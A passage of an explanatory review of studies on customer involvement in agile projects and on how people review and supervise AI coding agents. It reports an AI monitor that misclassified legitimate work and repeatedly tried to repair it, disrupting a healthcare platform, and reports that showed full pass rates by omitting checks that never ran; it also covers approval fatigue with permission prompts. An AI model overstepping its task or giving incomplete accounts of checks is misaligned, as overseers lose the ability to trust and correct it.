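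Requests for clarification were the most common type of message on the list, and the customer also used the list to add and change stories between planning meetings. The Finnish team in Korkala's fourth project relied on email too, but its developers asked very little and got almost no answers, whereas the Czech developers asked a lot and got answers. The customers' willingness to take part probably mattered more than the medium. Korkala and Abrahamsson reached a similar view when they compared their own projects with this one.

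The team delivered 65 stories in just under six months. The customer later reported 15 defects, a rate below published industry averages. He was very satisfied with the communication but neutral about the features, because the team had cut some of them to meet a fixed deadline. Layman and colleagues rightly called their explanations conjectures. They began collecting data several months after the project had ended, and one of them worked for the company that supplied the developers. The new customer, the mailing list and the fixed deadline were introduced at around the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The supplier's development manager also worked at the customer's site, had known the company for five years and could answer many technical questions himself, an advantage that most distributed teams lack.

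### Daily contact and budget overruns

In *The Relationship between Customer Collaboration and Software Project Overruns*, Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund interviewed the managers of 18 projects at a Norwegian software consultancy and compared the effort each project took with the estimate at the planning stage. The company chose the projects without knowing the research questions. The eleven projects with daily customer contact overran their estimates by 9 percent on average. The other seven overran by an average of 58 percent according to the paper's summary, or 55 percent according to its list of individual projects.

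Two projects with large overruns account for much of the difference. One took 2.7 times its estimated effort, and the other took nearly twice its estimate. Without the worst one, the average overrun for projects with less frequent contact falls to 36 percent. The median overruns in the project list are also closer together than the averages, at 19 percent with daily contact and 29 percent without it. Daily contact may do more to prevent very large overruns than to improve ordinary projects, though two projects are very little evidence for that.

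The consultancy also tended to know the technology better on the projects with daily contact. Readers can use the list of projects to compare those where the consultancy's knowledge was similar.

| Technical knowledge | Average overrun with daily contact | Average overrun with less frequent contact |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −4% (7 projects) | 32% (2 projects) |
| Okay | 30% (4 projects) | 74% (4 projects) |
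| Bad | No projects | 26% (1 project) |

Projects with daily contact did better at both levels of technical knowledge where a comparison is possible, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. But the groups are tiny, and success could be causing the contact, since customers may enjoy talking to a team whose project is going well and avoid one that keeps bringing bad news. Overruns also measure only how well a team predicted its effort, not whether anyone wanted what it delivered.

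The managers also rated their customers on collaboration, IT competence, decisions and clarity of goals. Projects with highly rated customers overran by 23 percent and the others by 33 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund suggested that managers may be too eager to blame overruns on incompetent customers. Most of these customers may also have been good enough, since the average ratings were favourable.

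Frequent contact with clients can be formally arranged. Racheva and Daneva, in *Clients' participation in software projects*, compared an agile Dutch company with one that planned its projects in advance and delivered them in large releases. The second company wrote weekly sessions with the client into its contracts. Between sessions, developers recorded their questions as formal requests for information. The company also paid for its staff to learn how the client's industry worked, which should reduce the number of questions. Unlike a request, a contract entitles a supplier to the client's time, though a question that comes up just after a session may wait a week. Racheva and Daneva concluded that close participation led to satisfied clients at both companies, but they interviewed only three people, all employees of the suppliers.

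### Surveys of presence and skill

Surveys reach more projects than case studies, but they usually collect opinions instead of measurements. Rumpe and Schröder (2014), in *Quantitative Survey on Extreme Programming Projects*, reported on 45 questionnaires that XP practitioners filled in during the summer of 2001. Respondents saw the frequent absence of the customer as a high risk. The two XP practices they named as most in need of improvement were the metaphor (a shared story about how the system works), which many of them didn't understand, and the on-site customer, because customers were not available enough. One respondent wrote that the customer "was very busy on other projects".

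About 80 percent of the projects nominally had at least one customer, but several of these customers were project managers, salespeople or the programmers themselves. A survey that asks only whether a team has a customer will therefore overestimate how many teams have access to a real one. Respondents disagreed about how much a customer's absence mattered. One called it very dangerous because the team lost focus, while another thought it was not too dangerous because the requirements were clear and the team met the customer regularly.

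The survey can't show who was right, because its respondents rated 44 of the 45 projects as successes and the other as a partial success, leaving no failures for comparison. Rumpe and Schröder acknowledged that they might have reached only supporters of XP, and that developers may rate their own work more favourably than customers would.

Later surveys included more questions about the customer's knowledge. In *Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects* (2017), respondents from several countries blamed incomplete requirements on inexperienced product owners and on needs so obvious to the customer that nobody mentioned them. More time with the customer helps with the second problem only if someone notices that a requirement is missing, and the silent teams in Finland did not. The case study *Measuring customer contribution to the agile software development process* lists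 active customer participation among the three most important factors in success.

The most detailed survey of product owners' skills is the Dutch study *HOW CAN SCRUM BE SUCCESFUL?* (Oomen, De Waal and colleagues, 2017). It surveyed 141 people with experience of Scrum, of whom 49 were product owners and most of the rest team members or business stakeholders. It tested which of ten competences, drawn from a European framework for IT jobs, were associated with an effective team and satisfied stakeholders. Relationship management and user support predicted both, and backlog management also predicted team effectiveness. The statistical models explained about 21 percent of the variation in team effectiveness and 39 percent in stakeholder satisfaction.

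These results are plausible, but the same person rated both the product owner and the outcome, and a stakeholder who is pleased with a project will probably think well of whoever ran it. This seems to have happened here, since nine of the ten competences correlated with higher satisfaction among business stakeholders, including several that have little to do with one another, while only three did among product owners. The survey also found that skill at developing business and product plans predicted lower stakeholder satisfaction after controlling for the other competences. Taken alone, that skill correlated with higher stakeholder satisfaction, so the negative result may come from overlap between the competences and is no reason to avoid product owners who plan well.

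Oomen and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and social media, so the percentages may not hold for Dutch companies in general. They also did not ask how many hours product owners were available. A product owner with excellent relationships but no time would be rated highly for competence, even if the team waited days for an answer. Schwarz, Baham and Davis noted in *An Investigation Into Product Owner Practices in Scrum Implementations* that few studies take the product owner's perspective. They examined how product owners' practices affected their perceptions of success, so their results again rely on people judging projects for which they were responsible.

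Recent studies provide little evidence about availability either. In *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), 55 percent of participants valued a multidisciplinary product owner team that included a pilot, because it could clarify requirements in real time. They were comparing it with their earlier experience of waterfall, and the study did not measure how quickly the team answered questions. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) covers product owners who use AI for requirements work at the software company XITASO. The researchers interviewed eight of the 17 who were actively using it, choosing people with at least five years' experience whom colleagues had recommended. This sample can show how skilled users work with the tools, but it is unsuitable for estimating how much time an ordinary product owner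 has for a team.

A simple survey of availability could ask product owners to keep a diary for two weeks, recording when developers could reach them, how long they spent answering questions, and how long they spent getting other people to agree. Developers could log when they asked each question and when they got a usable answer. Comparing the two records would show how often developers wait for product owners who believe they are available.

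## Records of AI-written code and the people who review it

Companies seldom record how long a product owner takes to answer a question, but developers' tools automatically record every change to the code and who approved it. Most of these records concern pull requests, which are code changes that a developer or an agent submits for review before they join the main code. Two large studies from 2026 use such records to examine what happened after AI began to write much of the code. Both conclude that human work later in the process limited the gains. But the records mainly cover technical review and shipping, so they provide only limited evidence about customers.

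### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal: within twelve months, use AI to double the monthly number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

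Developers who adopted AI early were already much more productive than the others, so comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change among the developer's colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50 percent while that of such colleagues rises by 20 percent, the estimated gain from AI is about 25 percent. This design is called staggered difference-in-differences, because people start at different times. It assumes that developers' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' if they had not started using AI.

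The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. The size of the effect is uncertain, since other standard methods give an average gain from adoption of between 14 and 42 percent. Developers also chose how heavily to use the tools, and more productive people may use them more.

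People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The researchers could not tell how useful the extra lines were, because they had no records of releases or of the issue tracker, where a company lists the features and repairs it wants.

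### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company used mostly automated reviewers to handle the extra work, and people commented on a smaller share of the changes.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
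|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell, but since there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with one must have risen by roughly two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It seems that each person had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and that the extra work went to machines or got a quick approval. But the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

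He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-authored ones waited about 15 percent longer for a first human review, and then took about 20 percent longer to be merged or closed. They attracted about 9 percent more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The researchers attribute the delay to limited review capacity. It's also possible that developers who were busy with several agents were slow to respond to comments, and the timestamps alone can't rule this out.

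Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first recorded change to completion at the peak in 2025. The figure fell in 2026, mainly because fewer changes received a detailed human review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before volume rose, at least 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. An overloaded manager in the queueing model can similarly keep up by deciding faster.

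The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. But the gap disappears when the paper weights its results by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit many AI-written changes. The review rate for the most prolific submitters was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were common, and later fell below 30 percent. Some of the apparent effect of AI may therefore come from the number of changes these people submit.

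Reviewers also seem to choose where to spend their time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. They skipped review for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8 and 14 percent for every type of work. This roughly matches the strategy for a busy reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, though a technically safe change may still be one nobody wanted.

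Even a missing review is hard to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular public projects, and a recorded human reviewer for about 16 percent. They warn that maintainers, the people who run these projects, may inspect a change without leaving a comment. A developer directing an agent may also have checked its work before submitting it.

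### Why stable reverts don't settle quality

Reverts, which undo changes after they have joined the main code, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but pull requests rose about 1.8 times. If lighter review had let through many more serious errors, the share of reverts should have risen.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and people who examine less code may notice fewer problems. Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, which is easier when an agent can write the repair. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of work, but without the issue tracker the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

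The researchers checked whether developers who made an AI-written change soon fixed a bug in the same project. A bug fix followed within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. However, a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often, so developers who used AI seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't know whether the fix concerned the same part of the code.

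Some problems would not appear in these figures. Code may become harder to maintain over several years, or fail in a way that customers report by telephone. The company may also have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-authored, which would make AI's record look better. Reverts are also a poor measure of acceptance, because developers have no reason to undo a refund screen whose code works, even if the support staff avoid it for years.

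### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed code further towards its users. Their study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and collaborate on code. It combines public activity on the site with confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, showing when people used its AI tools. The study compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

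They used a matched event study, which follows people before and after an event and compares them with similar people who didn't experience it. The event was a developer's first use of a tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous twelve weeks and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date a year earlier. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. They then measured each developer's weekly output relative to that developer's earlier average, and based their main results on weeks 21 to 30.

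People often adopt a tool just before a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had a burst of activity that soon faded. Users of Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, settled at about 23 percent more commits (sets of code changes that a developer saves together). Interactive AI agents were associated with a lasting 109 percent increase in commits, too much for busy periods alone to explain.

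| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The effect shrinks at nearly every step from lines of code to releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. Wordy AI code may explain part of the early drop, but it doesn't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the first figure includes commits by autonomous agents, while the second excludes these agents because they can't publish releases themselves. Without them, commits rose about 140 percent and releases 30 percent, which is still a large gap.

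The figures for releases are also less reliable than those for commits. They cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting a tool, and the effect builds up gradually instead of appearing at adoption. Releases rose by 29 percent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. These groups may contain different kinds of developer, so the difference doesn't show that one tool is better at getting software published.

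Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the model of complementary inputs described earlier, in which an elasticity of 0.25 means that human effort and machine output are poor substitutes. They fitted the elasticity and the weight of earlier output to autocomplete's five effects beyond lines of code. They used only autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines, while agents also help with later steps. With the same two values, the model underpredicted interactive agents' gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. They call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive. The 0.25 is therefore a poor guide to what limits people who use today's agents. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later steps.

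Their model also combines several kinds of human effort, including review, coordination and design decisions, so a shortage of any of them would produce the same shrinking pattern. The estimate can't show whether a project waited for a colleague to read the code, a customer to try the product or its developer to find time.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores to see whether more software reached the public. In Apple's store, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps in Google's Play Store rose from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after years of decline. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though this growth began before agents were widespread. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

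For the first three of these stores, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. The additional apps therefore had very few users.

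These figures come closer to measuring acceptance than any others in the two studies, since people who download an app have at least some interest in it. Demirer and colleagues give two explanations that they can't separate. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have trouble finding them. Search results and recommendations can't give every app more attention when the number of apps doubles, and people have limited time to use them. Total use might have stayed the same even if a customer had approved every new app, so the figures don't show that developers built the wrong things because nobody told them what was wanted.

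Adoption may also be slow. The study covered little more than a year after agents became widely available, and a good app may need several rounds of feedback before it spreads. Ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value, because a small tool may save its few users a lot of time. The app stores also exclude most of the software that companies build for their own staff, like the shop's refund screen.

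### Other reasons why releases lag behind code

When code takes little effort to write, developers can try things they would previously have left alone. In a company survey, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 24 percent of 74 answers about an agent's main value mentioned exploration and a wider range of tasks worth attempting. If a developer uses an agent to try ten ideas and drops nine, commits rise much more than releases. That gap may reflect a sensible way to work rather than a shortage of human judgement.

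Some of the extra output is not very useful. Respondents to the same survey said that part of their agent use produced nothing valuable. Of the 299 who answered a question about their colleagues' work, 55 percent had handled material they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Poor output can also create a shortage of reviewers, so the two explanations overlap.

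The number of releases also doesn't measure their size. A team that releases a new version every month could double the features in each one without increasing its number of releases. Many public projects on GitHub probably have no customer or product owner apart from the developers themselves. If the number of releases also grows slowly in those projects, an unavailable customer can't be the reason.

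Neither study compares these projects with ones that have a separate customer. That comparison would test whether customers delay the work. If customer decisions are the main limit, commits should turn into releases more readily where developers build for themselves. If technical review is the main limit, projects with similar numbers of reviewers should show similar gaps between commits and releases, whoever the customer is.

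### What rejected changes reveal about what people wanted

The reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests might show whether agents mostly build things nobody wants. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests by hand. Maintainers had called the feature unwanted in only 24 of them, or 4 percent. However, 228, or 38 percent, had closed without meaningful human involvement. Excluding these raises the unwanted share to about 6 percent.

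This is probably an underestimate, because a maintainer who doesn't want a feature may just ignore it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback from reviewers on 67.9 percent of its rejected pull requests. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 36 percent of 353 rejections followed visible technical failures and 31 percent involved workflow issues, such as duplicate or outdated work. The reasons for the remaining 33 percent were unknown.

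Other research suggests that local knowledge matters more than these figures imply. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of pull requests made with Claude Code in which most rejections with a stated reason reflected the project's context. The agent may not have known what the maintainers wanted, or a colleague may have already solved the problem. Researchers would have to read each discussion to tell which.

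Rejected pull requests also don't reveal the misunderstandings that matter most for customer availability. If a developer gives an agent the wrong refund rule, the agent may implement it perfectly, and a colleague who doesn't know the rule either may approve the code. The pull request then counts as a success. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others, which shows that colleagues were willing to approve them. The customer's opinion is more likely to appear in the issue tracker, in a request that someone reopened or rewrote after seeing the result.

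### How long agents wait for people

Agents' logs show more directly how long they wait. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The agents spent 92.3 percent of total session time waiting for the person's next message. The AI model's work took 3.3 percent, and running tools took most of the rest.

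Most of the waiting behind the 92.3 percent figure came from sessions that people left open for hours or days, perhaps overnight. If each gap is capped at an hour, the share falls to 64.3 percent. The median session had a single request and so no wait for another message. When there was a wait, the median was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten lasted longer than about 20 minutes. Developers usually either replied quickly or had nothing more to ask.

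*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found a similar pattern in 35,037 sessions from everyday use. The median session was active for only 20 percent of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. Some agents were waiting for a person to approve an action or give another instruction, and others for another agent. An idle agent doesn't necessarily delay a project, since its supervisor may be reading its last result or directing other agents.

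Zhu and colleagues' logs also contain evidence about clarifying questions that their main figure leaves out. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and the researchers count the wait for an answer as tool time rather than time spent waiting for a person. They report that these calls can take minutes. The published data include timestamps, so other researchers could probably work out how often agents asked questions and how long they waited for answers.

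But such an analysis would measure only the developer's decision delay. Suppose an agent asks whether large refunds need a manager's approval, and the developer immediately tells it to assume so. The log shows an answer within seconds, even if the support manager takes two days to say that the assumption was wrong. If the developer instead asks the support manager before replying, the log shows a two-day gap that can't be distinguished from one caused by a long weekend.

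### The few studies of product decisions

Studies that ask about requirements directly are much smaller. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), researchers asked 20 people who build software-engineering agents how AI had changed their own work. Sixteen said implementation had become faster, and none said it had slowed. Requirements, coordination and problem framing remained largely unchanged. This is consistent with human decisions becoming a larger part of the job, but the participants often make tools for people like themselves, so they may need to consult customers less than most developers do.

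*Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026) followed developers over time. The second most common theme in its interviews was difficulty understanding the business, the system and the requirements. Participants also described waiting for other teams to give them access, approvals, answers and validation. The study reports delays that pull request records miss, but it doesn't establish whether those delays grew as AI made coding faster.

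*Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, the interview study at XITASO, examines product decisions most closely. Seven of the eight product owners used AI to tidy and complete the backlog but set priorities themselves because the tools prioritized unreliably. One connected Claude Code to the project's code to check whether a requirement was feasible without waiting for a meeting with the developers, who then had no part in shaping that requirement. Another found that AI had written a user story that required users to register every time they logged in.

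The study concludes that individual product owners gained time, while team processes and the customer's readiness remained the bottleneck. This is the most direct support for the idea that customers limit fast development, but it comes from one company, where a senior colleague did the interviews, and nobody measured how long customers took to answer. Some of XITASO's customers also forbid AI or restrict the tools, so a customer's rules can slow the work, as can its absence. The paper argues that requirements depend on people reaching agreement in conversation, which they can speed up only so much. If so, a product owner who uses AI to write more stories may just give the customer more to agree on.

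## How people supervise fast agents in practice

Pull request records begin when the code is finished, so they leave out the decisions a supervisor makes before and during the work. Companies that sell agents can see many of these decisions in their usage data, and some teams have described how they spend their time when agents run for hours.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. For Claude Code, it measures the length of a turn, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Long unattended runs were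 therefore growing but still rare in interactive use.

Claude Code by default required users to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20 percent of the time, and people with around 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

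Anthropic thinks users change their supervision strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone more than 90 percent of the time.

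The two rates are hard to compare because an approval applies to one action and an interruption to a whole turn. Someone who approves ten actions in each of ten turns makes 100 small decisions, perhaps carelessly, while someone who interrupts one of the ten turns and lets the rest run makes only one. Experienced users therefore probably make far fewer decisions for the same amount of work. The study didn't measure which mistakes they miss, so it's unclear whether they interrupt at the right moments.

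Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In 32 percent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is clearly supervision. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 percent of interruptions changed the requirements. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

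Data from Anthropic's own staff are more encouraging. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved during those months, so people may have had less to correct. The study shows that experienced users pay less attention to each action. It suggests, but does not prove, that they use the rest of their attention better.

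Agents can also choose when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An agent that reliably asks saves people's attention because nobody has to watch it. However, Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

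### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

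People therefore did most of the clarification themselves. But the agent made nearly a third of the planning decisions, and the study doesn't report how many of them the user noticed. On the refund screen, one of these decisions might be whether a clerk has to enter a reason for each refund. The developer may be glad not to be asked about this, even though the support manager may care a lot about the answer.

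People who knew the subject of the task got more work from each instruction. A novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about twelve. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level or above. Knowledge of programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the success rates for all of the ten largest occupations were within seven percentage points of the rate for software professionals.

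This is good news for a support manager who wants to direct an agent herself. But "verified success" means the session contained evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the result. A model judged both expertise and success from the same conversation, so a user who gives precise instructions may look better on both measures.

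### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Users accepted 93 percent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

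Most of the requests concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, showed them a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

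The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people may be more careful at work. Testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. Still, the decline suggests the support manager's fiftieth decision of the day may be much worse than her first.

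### A product of about a million lines

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI began building a product with a rule that people would write none of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reported that five months later the product had about a million lines, all written by OpenAI's agent Codex. Three engineers had directed most of the work, and the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests. To read all the code between them, the three would each have had to read about 3,000 lines every working day.

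As the agents produced more, the bottleneck became what Lopopolo called "human QA capacity". QA, or quality assurance, seems to mean using the product to check that it works as it should, so the term covers both acceptance and part of technical review. The team therefore gave the agents ways to check their own work. An agent could start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it and read its logs. It could also record one video of a fault and another of the repair.

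The engineers also handed most technical review to agents. Agents reviewed one another's changes until the reviewing agents approved them, and a person could look at a pull request but didn't have to. Automatic checks enforced a strict code structure. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they wrote down their standards and set agents to look for violations. They could review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute.

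The team also merged changes quickly, because Lopopolo thought corrections were easy and waiting wasted a lot of time. Under the earlier model, those are the conditions for guessing instead of waiting. Merging quickly suits an internal tool, whose users can complain to the people who build it, much better than it would suit a refund rule.

People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the outcomes. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that people did most of their code review after merging, and used a sample of the code to work out where the agents were struggling. A person also had to approve a quick test of the app before each release, so the team had in effect moved the compulsory human check from every change to every release.

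Switching between agents became the next limit. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, wrote that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five sessions at once. With more, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity dropped. In the fan-out formula, three to five sessions would mean that an agent ran two to four times as long as each interaction took.

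Their solution was Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task in the issue tracker and leaves people to review the results. On some teams, the number of merged pull requests rose sixfold in three weeks. But engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through a task, and some results missed the goal completely. When a reviewer rejects a result, the system discards the work and starts again, ideally after someone has worked out what the agent was missing. Engineers still worked directly with agents on ambiguous problems and tasks that needed strong judgement.

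Symphony also lets a product manager or designer request a feature without going through an engineer, and sends back a video of the feature in use. That removes one proxy. At the shop, the support manager could watch such a video in a few minutes, though she might still want to try the screen during a difficult call.

OpenAI's account omits most of the evidence needed to judge whether this worked, including how many faults reached users, how many hours people spent checking, and how often the team built a feature that nobody wanted. Lopopolo estimated that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no comparison project supports the estimate. He acknowledged that the team didn't yet know how well the code's structure would hold up over the years or where human judgement was most useful.

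Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noted that the measures OpenAI described mostly keep the code tidy and maintainable. She found no verification of what the product does in OpenAI's account. She also noted that OpenAI benefits if people believe that AI can maintain large programs. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, some daily, which is some evidence that it was useful. But the engineers were building a productivity tool for their own colleagues, so they had unusually easy access to their customers.

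### Control without reading the code

The OpenAI engineers could read the code but didn't have time. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform operator who had no formal training in software, so she would have learned little from reading its code. The platform handled scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes for a healthcare practice. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it. The study draws on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records.

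The operator controlled the project at a few points where a decision had lasting consequences. She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach before it started work. After the change passed its tests and a separate agent reviewed it, she tried it in a private copy of the system. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data. She also decided which lessons to add to the rulebook that the main agent reread at the start of every session.

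This worked well for anything she could see, because she could open a page and judge whether it did what she wanted, much as the support manager could try a refund screen. The failures that Ferris and Bonilla describe mostly involved things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting an error.

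Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never start and the other 90 pass, such a report shows 100 percent. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had faults introduced on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. This is a practical way for someone who can't read code to check a technical reviewer, because she only needs to know that the fault is there and whether it is detected. But each new reviewing agent also gave her another report to judge, and to do that she had to know what the agent had looked at and how much its verdict could show.

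Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside security references and found that the checks already covered 69 of 84 items. Covering an item doesn't mean the check works, and they don't claim the platform was secure. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems. Ferris and Bonilla also didn't compare her way of working with any other, and they relied mainly on her account of a system she had designed. The specific failures she reported are more convincing than the overall success, because she had little reason to invent them and the researchers checked her account against project records where they could.

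### Eleven days to port Bun

Jarred Sumner supervised many more agents than the operator did, but he had far fewer decisions to make about what the software should do. He created Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he did this in 11 days with up to 64 agents working at once. He estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year.

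He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, and the model turned that discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In his account, the only two big questions were whether to port everything at once and how closely to follow the original. He chose to port everything at once and to change as little as possible.

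The answers to most of the other questions were in the existing program. An agent that needed to know how Bun should handle an unusual input could read the Zig code. Bun's more than 60,000 tests, which make over a million individual checks on some systems, covered much of the acceptance testing. The tests were written in a third language, so they could check the old and new versions in the same way.

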